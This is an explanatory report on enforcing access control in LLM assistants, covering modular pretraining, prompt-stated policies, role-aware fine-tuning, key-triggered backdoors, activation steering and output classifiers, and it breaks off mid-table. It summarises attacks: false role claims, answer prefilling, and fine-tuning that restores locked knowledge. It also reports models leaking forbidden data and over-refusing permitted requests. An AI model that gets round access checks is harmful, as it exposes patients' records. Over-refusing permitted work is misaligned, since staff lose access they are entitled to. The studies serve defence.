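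As part of a wider proposal for verified access, Wybitul's 2025 paper suggested keeping sensitive knowledge in expert modules inside a single model. The developer would first make a model unlearn the sensitive topics, then train a new model from the result with one module per topic. A question about virology would activate the virology module. A program outside the model would detect the activation and stop the answer if the user wasn't authorized to see it. An attacker who prevented the activation to avoid detection would also lose access to the knowledge. Wybitul called the method "entirely theoretical".

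An existing technique that can help is gradient routing. A model learns by adjusting its weights according to gradients, which are numbers that indicate how to change each weight to improve the prediction. Gradient routing lets text on a chosen topic change only some of the weights, so the developer can later delete the knowledge stored there. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used an improved version to isolate biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. After they deleted the biology weights, restoring the lost performance took further training on 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. After RMU, an unlearning method, it took only 13 million.

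That experiment removed biology for everyone. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, made the removal reversible. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive topic to every layer of the model. If h is the input to the layer, its output is:

output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + … + mₙ × moduleₙ(h), where each m is 0 or 1

Setting m to 0 switches a module off. Four topics therefore give 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model from one training run. In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model learned from general text and four special topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Training worked as follows:

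1. On general text, the core always learned. In a fifth of the batches, one random module was on as well, so that the core would work with or without it.
2. On virology text, the core and the virology module made predictions together. The module always learned from the text, but the core did so only half the time.
3. After training, the operator could switch on any combination of modules.

Roland and colleagues score the results by compute ratio. A ratio of 0.77 on a topic means that the model predicts text on it as well as an ordinary model does after 77% of its training. In a smaller test on children's stories, they removed some story topics and then tried to restore them with a little further training:

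| Method | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models on filtered data | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Filtering left almost the same ratio as this 0.77. Both are high for a topic that is supposed to be gone, because stories on different topics share most of their language and a model can learn that shared language from the other stories. Unlearning failed the test because the attack restored nearly everything.

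GRAM's results also stayed close to those of filtering on the four real topics, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. On removed topics, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size, but Roland and colleagues note that they were still better at those topics than smaller models. A large enough model could therefore remain dangerous with the module off.

LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM when only one was active. They got worse when several were active together, as in the experiments by Jayaraman and colleagues, while GRAM's modules combined without loss. GRAM also coped better with missing labels. When half the training text had no label, the ratio on removed topics was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or LoRA. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from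 unlabelled virology text. Coping with missing labels could matter a great deal, because no company can label all of its training data correctly.

The experiments support only part of Wybitul's proposal. They show that a developer can confine a topic to a removable module and activate that module for some users. In GRAM, though, the operator chooses which modules to activate, and the model doesn't activate them itself when a question needs them. No one has yet tested whether a module's activation could reliably reveal a forbidden question.

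The results also call for caution because the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens per topic, and a better-equipped one would probably recover more. The scores measure how well the model predicts text, not whether it can help somebody carry out a dangerous task. Roland and colleagues also don't know how instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, would affect the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that none of the company's production models use GRAM and that the company isn't sure any will. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too closely tied to general biology or programming for any method to separate the two.

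GRAM's modules cover broad subjects, which is too coarse for a hospital that needs to separate one patient's letters from another's. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method, developed at about the same time, that isolates knowledge by its source. Its model averaged 56.0% on four standard benchmarks, against 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size, so the isolation did not measurably lower scores on those tests. But a hospital's permissions change with every shift, and a filter on retrieved records can follow those changes without training. It is safer to leave facts about individual patients out of the weights and let the model look them up.

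## How reliably does a model apply an access policy written in its prompt?

The easiest way to add access control to an assistant is to write the rules in its prompt. For example, the prompt can state that the user is a billing clerk, that billing clerks may read appointments and invoices but not diagnoses, and that the model must refuse anything else. This requires no document labels, indexes or adapter training, and an administrator can change a rule by editing a sentence. But the model is then both the decision point and the enforcement point. If the diagnosis is also in the prompt and the model applies the rule incorrectly, no other control stops the clerk from seeing it.

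Researchers need requests with known correct decisions to measure how often models decide wrongly. Database questions suit this well, because ordinary software can list the tables and columns a query uses and check them against a role's permissions.

### Three designs tested on database questions

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, used two public collections of database questions, Spider and BIRD, and gave every database four roles. The first role could read everything and the second only some of the tables. The third could read every table but only certain columns, and the fourth a few non-sensitive tables. A deterministic program labelled each question "permit" if the role's tables and columns were enough to answer it, and "deny" otherwise. They compared three designs:

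1. One model receives the policy, the user, the question and the schema (the list of tables and columns). It either writes an SQL query or refuses.
2. One model writes the query without seeing the policy. A second model, the verifier, compares the query with the policy and allows or denies it.
3. One model decides alone, as in the first design, after fine-tuning on Spider questions paired with the correct query or refusal.

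They scored the refusals by precision, recall and F1, the measures used earlier for the ARBITER filter. Over-refusals lower precision, false permits lower recall, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For every 1,000 forbidden requests, the published precision and recall imply roughly these numbers of errors:

| Design | Test | F1 | False permits | Over-refusals |
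|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | Spider | 0.797 | 292 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a verifier | Spider | 0.877 | 138 | 103 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | Spider | 0.933 | 71 | 64 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | BIRD | 0.663 | 193 | 629 |

The verifier more than halved the false permits and raised over-refusals by about half. A hospital would probably accept that trade, but the verifier still let through about one forbidden request in seven. It probably helped because a finished query names its tables and columns, so the second model can check them against the policy instead of inferring them from the question. All four models that Klisura and colleagues tested improved with a verifier when their prompts contained no worked examples. But GPT-4o-mini did worse with the verifier than without it when its prompt included examples (0.775 against 0.832 on Spider), so the benefit is less consistent than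 they suggest.

The fine-tuned Mistral had the best score on Spider, the collection it was trained on, but it did badly on BIRD, mostly because it refused too many permitted requests. Its F1 of 0.663 on BIRD is about what a program that refuses everything would get if half the requests were forbidden, since a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5 give an F1 of 0.667. Replacing the verifier with a weaker model also led to over-refusal. When Llama 3.1 checked GPT-4o-mini's queries on Spider, F1 fell to 0.675 because nearly half of the refusals were wrong.

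Long policies made every design less reliable. On BIRD, the F1 of GPT-4o-mini with a verifier fell from 0.90 with short policies (averaging about 2,700 characters) to 0.69 with long ones (about 22,700). The published figures conflict on which kind of error increased. Precision fell from 0.86 to 0.53 while recall stayed above 0.94, which suggests over-refusal. But the reported false-permit rate for long policies is 33%, which is impossible with a recall of 0.97. A hospital's full policy would be long, though the application could include only the rules for the clerk's role.

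Smaller models also produced mixed answers that began with "Access Denied" and then gave all or part of the query. Software that discards everything after a refusal would remove the query, but a chat window would display it.

### Several permissions at once

OrgAccess, a benchmark from 2025, tests rules modelled on a company's hierarchy rather than on a database. It has 40 types of permission, such as limits on location or budget. In each test case, the user has one permission at the easy level, three at medium and five at hard. The model must decide whether to grant full access, partial access or none.

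Klisura and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on it, with and without a second model that checked the first one's reasoning against fixed rules. These are the F1 scores, averaged over the three possible decisions:

| Level | One model | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Medium | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Hard | 0.20 | 0.25 |

If the three decisions were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.33. At the medium and hard levels, the single model scored zero on full access, so it almost never granted full access to users who were entitled to everything they requested. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, scored between 0.72 and 0.86 on the three decisions at the easy level but only 0.25 to 0.27 at the hard level.

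These results are weaker evidence than the database tests. A language model generated most of the OrgAccess cases. People reviewed them, but the right decision is more debatable when five permissions interact than in the database tests, where a program compares lists of columns. Some of the low scores may therefore come from doubtful labels.

### Results from 2026

All the models in those tests are now superseded, and GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even in 2025. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, repeated the experiment with newer ones. They created new roles for Spider and BIRD and added LiveSQLBench, which imitates the work of large company databases. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of all requests on which the model broke the policy, and the second is the percentage that it wrongly refused:

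| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.0 / 10.4 | 29.7 / 5.1 | 25.4 / 12.2 |
| GPT-5 | 2.6 / 2.0 | 10.5 / 0.7 | 17.8 / 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 / 3.0 | 7.7 / 1.8 | 13.3 / 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 2.1 / 2.4 | 8.8 / 1.4 | 26.8 / 6.1 |

The newer models did much better on Spider, but they still broke the policy often on the harder databases. Violations became more common as questions required data from more tables. Reasoning before answering helped DeepSeek V3.2 a great deal; its non-reasoning variant broke the policy on 33.6% of Spider requests. But a small Snowflake model trained to reason often concluded that it should refuse and then wrote a query anyway.

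These violation rates overstate the risk of exposing forbidden data, because Fei and Yang also count cases where the model should have refused a question but instead wrote a query that uses only permitted columns. The user then gets a wrong answer but no forbidden data. On BIRD, GPT-5-mini's overall violation rate was 12.7%, but nearly two thirds of its violations were of this kind. It tried to read forbidden columns in about 4.5% of requests.

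Fei and Yang also tried leaving the forbidden columns out of the prompt. GPT-5-mini's violation rate rose to 26.8%, partly because it guessed the names of hidden columns and used them. It queried forbidden columns about twice as often as when the prompt listed them. If the query runs under the user's database role, as the section on retrieval describes, the database blocks these guesses. Fei and Yang also say that enforcement should stay in the database. They treat the model's compliance as a question of usefulness, because a model that understands the policy wastes less time on queries that the database will reject.

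The best result comes from a more recent test, *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It gave models 1,215 requests with policies written for two existing authorization engines, OpenFGA and Cedar, and compared the models' decisions with the engines'. Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, matched the engines on 99.1% of requests. It refused ten of the 767 permitted requests and approved one of the 448 forbidden ones, letting a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the forbidden requests. The policies came from public examples, which the models may have seen in training.

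### Would a near-perfect model be good enough?

One false permit in 448 is a rate of 0.2%. If a hospital's staff made 1,000 forbidden requests a week, about two would succeed. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, in which case twelve would succeed. Some organisations might accept this risk for meeting notes, but probably not for diagnoses.

The average also matters less than whether someone can find the requests where the model misapplies the policy. The requests in this test were ordinary, and as with ARBITER, a clerk who keeps rewording a question may get past the policy more often than the average suggests.

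A model's decision can also change with details that should be irrelevant. In Yang and colleagues' tests of shared assistants, GPT-5.2 guarded a confidential resource using a list of authorized users in its prompt. It never disclosed protected details when legitimate users were in the conversation with an attacker. When the researchers removed those users but kept the same attacker and access list, it disclosed some in 32% of conversations. Yang and colleagues favour authorization checks outside the model over enforcement by prompt alone.

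A model can make different decisions on identical requests. Jing and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B the same 80 permitted requests three times, changing only the random seed, and it approved 57, 41 and 71 of them. Qwen3.5-27B varied much less, approving 74, 73 and 74. An operator can reduce this variation by turning off random sampling, but the model would still be sensitive to wording.

Adding a second model can cause many wrongful refusals. Jing and colleagues combined Qwen3.5-27B with Safeguard, an OpenAI model for applying written policies, and required both to approve each request. This removed the single false permit but blocked 171 requests that the policy permitted and Qwen3.5-27B had approved. Staff who are refused that often may ask for broader permissions or for the check to be switched off.

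Ordinary code also fails, because programmers write faulty rules and even a correct rule gives the wrong result if the staff roster is out of date. But a model that reads the same roster is affected by the same error and adds errors of its own. Correcting a faulty rule fixes every request that the fault affected, whereas rewording a prompt may fix one case and break another. Jing and colleagues observed this when they switched from a plain question to a fixed output format. Most of these changes led the model to permit some requests it had not permitted before and to stop permitting others.

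A more basic problem with using these scores to justify a model as the enforcement point is that researchers could only calculate them because a program had already worked out the right decisions. Wherever such a program exists, the hospital can use it directly, and it will be faster and cheaper than the model. The 99.1% is good evidence that Qwen3.5-27B can follow an explicit policy, but it gives the hospital little reason to prefer the model to the policy engine.

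### LLMAC, a proposal for a model as decision point

*LLMAC* proposes replacing separate role-based, attribute-based and owner-controlled systems with a single decision point, a fine-tuned Mistral model. An application would send the model details of the user, action, resource and circumstances, and the model would return a decision with a plain-language explanation. The model learns the policy from training examples rather than from a prompt.

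The paper tests this on seven rules for a university homework system. For example, only the author may submit a piece of homework, and nobody may grade it until at least two people have reviewed it. The model reached 98.5% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for ABAC, 27.5% for owner-controlled access and 14.5% for RBAC.

This comparison is unfair to the older methods. The correct decisions came from a program that evaluated the seven rules, so that program would have scored 100%. The ABAC system scored zero on grading, even though the rule needs only one more condition:

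permit(u, r, a, e) = (a = grade) AND (r.review_count ≥ 2)

The low score therefore indicates that the ABAC system tested lacked a suitable rule, not that ABAC can't express one. The model was also only 92% accurate on replacing homework, which requires checking who the author is and whether the work has been submitted. The paper acknowledges that the model is slower than a rule engine and leaves prompt injection to future work.

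A model can explain its refusals, and "at least two reviews are needed before grading" is more helpful to a user than a bare refusal. But a rule engine can give the same explanation by attaching that sentence to the condition that failed. Its explanation would always match the actual reason, whereas a model can give a plausible explanation for a wrong decision.

### Where the rule is vague

The better argument for using models concerns policies that nobody has managed to write as code. A hospital might tell its staff to share "only what the billing team needs to resolve a patient's query". No field in the records holds that information, and what the team needs differs from one query to the next. *Contextual Candour* (2026) argues that permissions on whole documents can't capture such distinctions without a huge number of categories. In its design, the model reads everything and decides how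 much detail to give based on the user's role. A billing clerk might learn that the March invoice includes an operation, while a doctor also learns why the patient needed it. A filter that removes the whole operation note can't give the clerk this partial answer.

However, models seem to be least reliable on this kind of policy. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply written content-safety rules to conversations. Each policy had about twenty rules, and the model had to name every rule that the conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules had exceptions or extra conditions, and 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts. Naming the full set is much harder than giving a single yes or no, so these figures don't show how often a model would wrongly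 permit access. But they suggest that exceptions and local terminology, which are common in hospital policies, make a model's judgement considerably worse.

Here too, it is safer to use ordinary code to limit what the model can disclose. The hospital could let the clerk's assistant read only a short description of each operation, written for billing staff and approved by a doctor, and let the model decide how much of it to include. If the model includes too much, the clerk still sees only approved text, not the diagnosis.

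Models can also help write the rules. *RAISE* (2026) trains them to turn access requirements in plain English into policies in Cedar, which an ordinary policy engine then applies. A mistake in a policy would affect every request it covers, but an administrator can read and test the policy before it takes effect. Drafting also exposes gaps in the original wording. If a requirement lets doctors read the records of "patients in their care", somebody has to decide whether that includes a doctor covering the ward for one night.

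## Can training or steering make a model respect the user's role?

A model can misapply a policy that it reads in the prompt, so researchers have tried to make it respect the user's role by fine-tuning it on examples of who should get which answer, or by altering its internal calculations while it writes. If either method works, the clerk and the doctor could ask the same model about the March operation, and it would explain the operation only to the doctor.

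### Fine-tuning on examples labelled with roles

In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) trained models for an imaginary organisation with 20 roles. They used a flat version, in which 19 employees report to a chief executive, and a layered version, in which four managers each lead a small team. Senior roles inherit the permissions of the roles below them, as in an ordinary role hierarchy.

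The study used two sets of questions. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the first set to suit each role. For the second, software sorted Dolly, a public collection, into groups by topic and assigned the groups to roles. The second method produced some arbitrary rules, such as one that lets the chief executive, but not the HR manager, ask for the name of Amsterdam's largest train station.

Each question became four training examples:

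1. The lowest role allowed to ask it receives the answer.
2. That role's immediate superior also receives the answer.
3. A subordinate, or someone in another branch, is refused.
4. A role that doesn't exist in the organisation is refused.

The researchers compared a small classifier from the BERT family (models that label text instead of writing it), a larger language model trained to reply only "True" or "False", and a language model trained to write either the answer or a refusal. These are the results for the most accurate model of each design on the questions written by GPT-4.1 mini:

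| Design | Accuracy | False permits | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 85.6% | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| Language model as classifier | 89.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Language model that writes the answer | 85.3% | 30.0% | 5.5% |

Even the best design let through a quarter of the requests from real roles that lacked permission. Accuracy looks much better because the models rarely refused permitted requests, which apparently made up about five eighths of the cases used to calculate it. On Dolly, the best classifier reached 90.0% accuracy but still had a false-permit rate of 18.9%.

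The averages also combine two organisations in which accuracy differed greatly. One classifier, based on Llama 3.2 3B, was 96% accurate in the flat organisation but 80% accurate in the layered one, whose structure is more like a hospital's.

The classifiers refused almost every request from an invented role, but they did badly when the researchers corrupted a real role's label, for example by writing "1..2" for "1.2". The language-model classifier in the table accepted more than two thirds of the requests with corrupted labels. The application writes the label, so a corrupted one should appear only through a bug, but an ordinary policy engine would still refuse the request because it would find no matching role.

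Almheiri and colleagues also tested requests in which the user claimed to be the chief executive, typed in a false role or told the model to ignore the policy. They call this prompt injection, although here the misleading text comes from the user, not a document. The Llama 3.2 3B classifier resisted 70% of these attempts on average, and 87% after training on similar ones, but in one of the four test settings resistance rose only from 69% to 70%. The same model refused at least 99% of questions on topics banned for everyone, so restrictions that depend on the user's role seem much harder to learn than those that apply to all users.

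### A secret key in the system prompt

*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the role with a secret key of ten random tokens. An authorised user places the key in the system prompt, the part of the prompt that normally holds the operator's instructions. The model answers restricted questions when the key is present and refuses them otherwise. The method uses a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, for a legitimate purpose.

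The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes one of two given answers more likely than the other. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises:

loss = −log σ( β log [f(y⁺|x) / f₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [f(y⁻|x) / f₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here f gives the probabilities of the model being trained, and f₀ gives those of the original model. The parameter β sets how far the two may differ, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. When x contains the key, y⁺ is a full medical answer and y⁻ is a refusal. When x doesn't contain the key, y⁺ is the refusal and y⁻ is the medical answer.

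This worked well in a test on medical questions, where the published precision and recall imply that Llama 3 8B answered only about 0.5% of the questions asked without the key. The other test was closer to a hospital's problem, because it protected facts about 20 of the 200 fictitious authors the model had learned about in fine-tuning. Here Llama 3 answered about 11% of the protected questions without the key, and the two Llama 2 models answered about 17% and 1%. The F1 scores were still 97% to 99%, because protected questions without the key made up only 400 of the 4,400 test cases.

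An attacker is very unlikely to guess the key. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁵¹ possible ten-token keys, and every random key that Liu and colleagues tried failed. The key is more likely to leak. Everyone with access shares the same key, so a doctor who pastes it into an email gives it to every reader, and the model can't distinguish them from the doctor. The hospital's application could add the key itself after login, but the key would still be in the text of every privileged prompt and probably in the logs. The model has only one fixed key, so replacing it requires retraining.

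*Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested similar triggers on four models. None of the models granted access without the trigger. With it, three granted access every time and Gemma 2 did so 82% of the time. Training four triggers for different purposes into one model made Gemma's access trigger much less reliable, and later fine-tuning on programming data also weakened some triggers. Such failures mostly deny access to people who have the right trigger, which is safer than admitting people who don't, but they make it doubtful that one model could hold a separate trigger for each of many roles.

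Newer designs use the key to control the model's internal computation. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) scrambles the model's internal values unless the prompt contains a correct key. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) gives each organisation a special token that selects its adapter.

Someone who has the model's weights may not need the key. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which fine-tuning on a few examples restored abilities that a password was supposed to lock. In the paper's own design, the key is a list of instructions for rearranging about 5% of the weights. The model is first trained on general text in both the public and keyed arrangements, then on the private data in the keyed arrangement only.

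The researchers tested this with 400 invented biographies. The keyed model recalled every fact, while the public model recalled none. Fine-tuning the public model on half of the biographies revealed nothing about the other half, and having 85% of the key was barely more useful than having 5%. This is much stronger protection than a secret phrase in the prompt can provide. But the models had at most 650 million parameters, the method requires training from scratch, and the researchers do not prove that a better attack would fail.

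### A signal in the choice of words

*sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) hides the signal in the wording of the question, so the user does not have to give the model a key. The application authenticates the user, and a small language model then rewrites the question in vocabulary that marks the user as an expert or a layperson. A larger model, fine-tuned to recognise the two vocabularies, answers restricted questions only when they are in the expert's wording. Despite the similar name, sudoLLM is unrelated to SudoLM.

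To create the signal, the researchers split the less common tokens at random into two halves, one for each role. Common tokens are available to both. As the small model picks each token w, it changes the token's score for role x:

score_x(w) = score(w) if role x may use w, and score(w) − 10 otherwise

Subtracting 10 from a token's logit makes it about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others (e¹⁰), so the rewritten question mostly avoids it. In one example, the expert's version uses "essential" to describe a property where the layperson's uses "necessary". With the best small model rewriting the questions, another model answered about 88.5% of general questions correctly, against 89.2% with the original wording. With a weaker one, the score fell to about 76%. A hospital would also have to check that the rewriting never changes a drug's name or a dose.

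The results depend heavily on the model. The fine-tuned GPT-4o refused at least 99.8% of restricted medical and legal questions from laypeople, but it also refused 15% of experts' questions on one legal test. GPT-4.1-mini, trained on the same examples, failed to refuse 36% and 43% of laypeople's questions on two medical tests that were not part of its training.

Saha and colleagues then attacked the models by supplying the opening words of a forbidden answer. The attack succeeded against GPT-4o in about 0.5% of attempts, compared with 7% to 21% when the model had only written instructions. It succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini in 23% to 44% of attempts.

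The attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when it was repeated on GPT-4o with the expert's wording. The signal therefore works, but anyone who can supply it gets almost everything. Learning the word lists wouldn't help the clerk, because the application rewrites every question according to the login. A doctor's stolen password would help, as would a way to reach the larger model that bypasses the rewriting step.

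### Steering the model's activations

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer uses. Steering changes these numbers while the model runs but does not change the model's weights.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (AAAC for short) relies on the observation that the same question produces different activations under different permissions, and that these form fairly distinct clusters in the middle layers. The preparation requires no training of the model:

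1. Run a small set of sample questions, each labelled with a permission, through the model.
2. Choose the few layers where the clusters are most distinct.
3. At each chosen layer, average the activations of the questions' last tokens for each permission. This average is the permission's anchor.
4. Set two thresholds for how far a question's activation may lie from the user's anchor.

When an HR officer asks a question, the software adds up the distances between its activations and the HR anchors, giving some layers more weight than others. If the total is below the lower threshold, the model answers normally. If it is above the upper one, the software refuses. In between, it changes the activation h at each chosen layer to:

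h′ = h + α(c_HR − h) − β × the sum of (c_j − h) over every forbidden department j

The c terms are the anchors. With the default α of 0.6, the first correction moves the activation 60% of the way to the HR anchor. The second, with β at 0.02, pushes it slightly away from the anchors of departments such as finance and legal. The lower threshold is set so that 95% of permitted questions in a validation set fall below it, which means roughly one permitted question in twenty is steered or refused.

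The tests used 11,000 invented questions for five departments. In this table, the first figure in each cell is the rate of permission violations and the second is the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No permission information | Policy in the prompt | AAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% / 90.3% | 2.1% / 27.8% | 0.7% / 9.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.7% / 91.7% | 1.8% / 27.8% | 0.9% / 10.1% |
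| Gemma 7B | 3.6% / 89.4% | 3.3% / 31.0% | 0.5% / 8.4% |

The paper reports that violations fell by up to 86.5% and attack success by up to 90.7%. Both figures are relative reductions for Gemma, compared with a prompt that gave the model no permission information. In absolute terms, the violation rate fell by 3.1 percentage points and the attack success rate by 81 percentage points.

A prompt that states the policy is a fairer comparison, because a hospital would try that first. Compared with that prompt, AAAC cut violations by 50% to 85% and attack success by 64% to 73%. That is still a substantial improvement, but about one attack in eleven succeeded against AAAC.

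The violation rate counts restricted terms in the answers, so it may miss paraphrases. AAAC made answers 10% to 25% slower, and Gemma satisfied users' legitimate requests less often with AAAC (75%) than with a policy in the prompt (81%). The tests covered only single questions, and the method may work less well where departments' permissions overlap, according to the paper.

### Training the steering

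*Permit*, by some of the same researchers, trains the correction instead of calculating it from averages. It also addresses a different situation, where the restricted record is already in the prompt and the aim is to control how much of it the model discloses.

The researchers found that permissions change activations mainly along a small number of directions. Permit therefore learns a matrix R that reduces an activation of 4,096 numbers to 32, and for each permission k a small matrix W_k and a list of numbers b_k. It then computes:

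z = Rh

h′ = h + 0.5 × Rᵀ(W_k z + b_k − z)

All permissions share R, which has about 131,000 numbers. Each permission adds 1,056 more (32 × 32 + 32), whereas a typical adapter has hundreds of thousands or millions.

The tests used records from a simulated hospital system with four roles and four levels of access. For the same question about a patient, the lowest level yields only a general statement that the visit concerned health. The next adds age, sex and symptoms, the third adds the name, and the highest gives nearly the full record. A leak is any answer containing a forbidden field, and F1 here measures how accurately the answers reproduced the permitted facts:

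| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: leaks | Llama 3.1 8B: F1 | Qwen2.5 7B: leaks | Qwen2.5 7B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 0.853 | 97.0% | 0.773 |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 | 42.2% | 0.538 |
| ControlNet, an earlier steering method | 1.0% | 0.616 | 17.7% | 0.617 |
| Permit | 0.0% | 0.828 | 2.5% | 0.804 |

The F1 improvement of over 18% that the paper claims is in percentage points, measured against ControlNet. Compared with rules in the prompt, Permit greatly improved the answers on Qwen but left them about the same on Llama, where its benefit was removing leaks. When users pretended to have higher privileges, Llama leaked in 14.0% of cases with rules in the prompt and 1.0% with Permit.

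Permit's count of zero leaks is encouraging but doesn't prove that it is safe. If the test set had about 1,200 questions, as the published data split suggests, a true leak rate of up to about 0.25% would be consistent with finding none. The leak count, like AAAC's violation rate, also relies on matching text. Permit's tests don't include AAAC, and the two papers use different data and measures, so it is unclear which method steers better.

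### When roles change and attackers adapt

If a billing clerk becomes an HR officer, none of these models needs retraining, because the application can supply a different role or credential. Changing what a role may do is harder:

| Approach | To change a role's permissions | Tested with | General ability | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-labelled fine-tuning | Retrain the adapter | 20 roles | No standard test | 13% after training on similar attacks |
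| SudoLM | Retrain the model | 2 levels | 65.2% to 63.9% on MMLU (Llama 3) | None with random keys |
| sudoLLM | Retrain the model | 2 roles | Within 3 points on MMLU | About 0.5% (GPT-4o), 23–44% (GPT-4.1-mini) |
| AAAC | Build new anchors | 5 departments | No standard test | 8–10% |
| Permit | Train new steering values | 4 roles, 4 levels each | No standard test | 1.0% (Llama 3.1) |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The attacks differed too much to rank the methods by the last column. Steering appears easiest to update, although Permit trained all the permissions together and did not test adding one later.

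None of these five studies reports an attack refined over many attempts against its particular defence. A skilled outsider could, for example, search for text that keeps the activations below AAAC's thresholds. The published rates therefore apply to fairly simple attacks, and a determined attacker might succeed more often.

Unlike switching off an adapter, all five methods leave the restricted information available to the model, either in its weights or, with Permit, in the prompt. They only make the model less likely to reveal it. *Permit* offers no formal guarantee and recommends its method as an addition to existing access control. A hospital could reasonably use steering to adjust how much detail the clerk gets from a record that clerks may read in full.

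## What can a check on the finished answer catch?

If an earlier control fails and the diagnosis gets into the model's draft, the application can still stop it before the clerk reads it. A check on the output typically works in four steps:

1. The application holds back the draft.
2. A program sorts the draft into categories, such as "invoice" or "diagnosis".
3. The decision point compares these categories with the ones the user may read, taking the user's role from the login token.
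4. The application releases the draft, removes the forbidden part, refuses to answer or sets the draft aside for a person to review. It can log the decision in every case.

If C(answer) is the set of categories found in the answer and P(u) is the set that user u may read, the rule is:

release the answer to u only if C(answer) ⊆ P(u)

This comparison is ordinary code. Most errors come from C(answer), because the program has to work out the categories from the wording.

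Wybitul suggests choosing the system's action according to the program's confidence that an answer is restricted. The system would withhold an answer that is very probably restricted and tell the user which credential would give access. In doubtful cases, it would do extra logging and have the answer reviewed before the user receives it.

Redaction can leave clues in the remaining text, such as the name of a drug. Refusals can also reveal information. Suppose a clerk asks whether a patient has cancer. If the assistant answers "no" when the patient doesn't and refuses when the patient does, the clerk can take the refusal as a yes. To prevent this, the assistant would have to refuse that question for every patient, whatever the draft contains.

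### What each kind of check recognises

Pattern matching finds text with a fixed form. An NHS number, which identifies a patient in England, has ten digits, and the last is a check digit calculated from the other nine. A program that tests the check digit ignores about ten out of eleven random ten-digit numbers. Pattern matching is fast and always gives the same result for the same text, but it misses sensitive information that has no fixed form, such as "she starts chemotherapy on Monday".

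Data-loss-prevention (DLP) tools, which many companies already run on outgoing email, combine patterns with other rules. One rule might block any text that contains both a patient number and a term from a list of diseases. Bhatt and colleagues say that these tools target personal, health and financial data, but that companies also need to protect strategic plans and internal policies. These rarely have a recognisable form, so a pattern would not catch a plan to close a ward, for example.

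A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each answer a score, usually between 0 and 1. It can recognise the sentence about chemotherapy as health information without a list of terms, but it is less reliable on wording or subjects unlike its examples. A second language model can instead act as a judge, checking whether the answer breaks a written rule. As with a policy in the prompt, the rule is easy to change, but the model can misapply it.

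Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, compared the last two methods as defences against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to bypass a model's safeguards. They trained small classifiers to block information about chemical weapons. For the judges, they used a larger model with three different styles of prompt. The classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than any of the judges, added fewer refusals on ordinary traffic and cost less to run. Anthropic built both the classifiers and the judges, but the result is plausible because training can correct specific mistakes that a prompt leaves in place.

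### Why most blocked answers can be harmless

Suppose the hospital's assistant gives 100,000 answers a day, and 500 of them contain something the user may not read. A classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It blocks 475 restricted answers and lets 25 through. It also blocks 1% of the 99,500 good answers, which is 995. The share of blocks that are correct is:

475 / (475 + 995) ≈ 32%

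Two out of three blocks are therefore mistakes, although the classifier classifies 99% of all answers correctly. Good answers outnumber restricted ones by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces more blocks than the restricted answers do.

The hospital can move the threshold, the score above which it blocks an answer. The first and last rows below use invented but plausible error rates:

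| Threshold | Restricted answers caught | Good answers wrongly flagged | Leaks a day | Good answers blocked a day | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.1% | 100 | about 100 | 80% |
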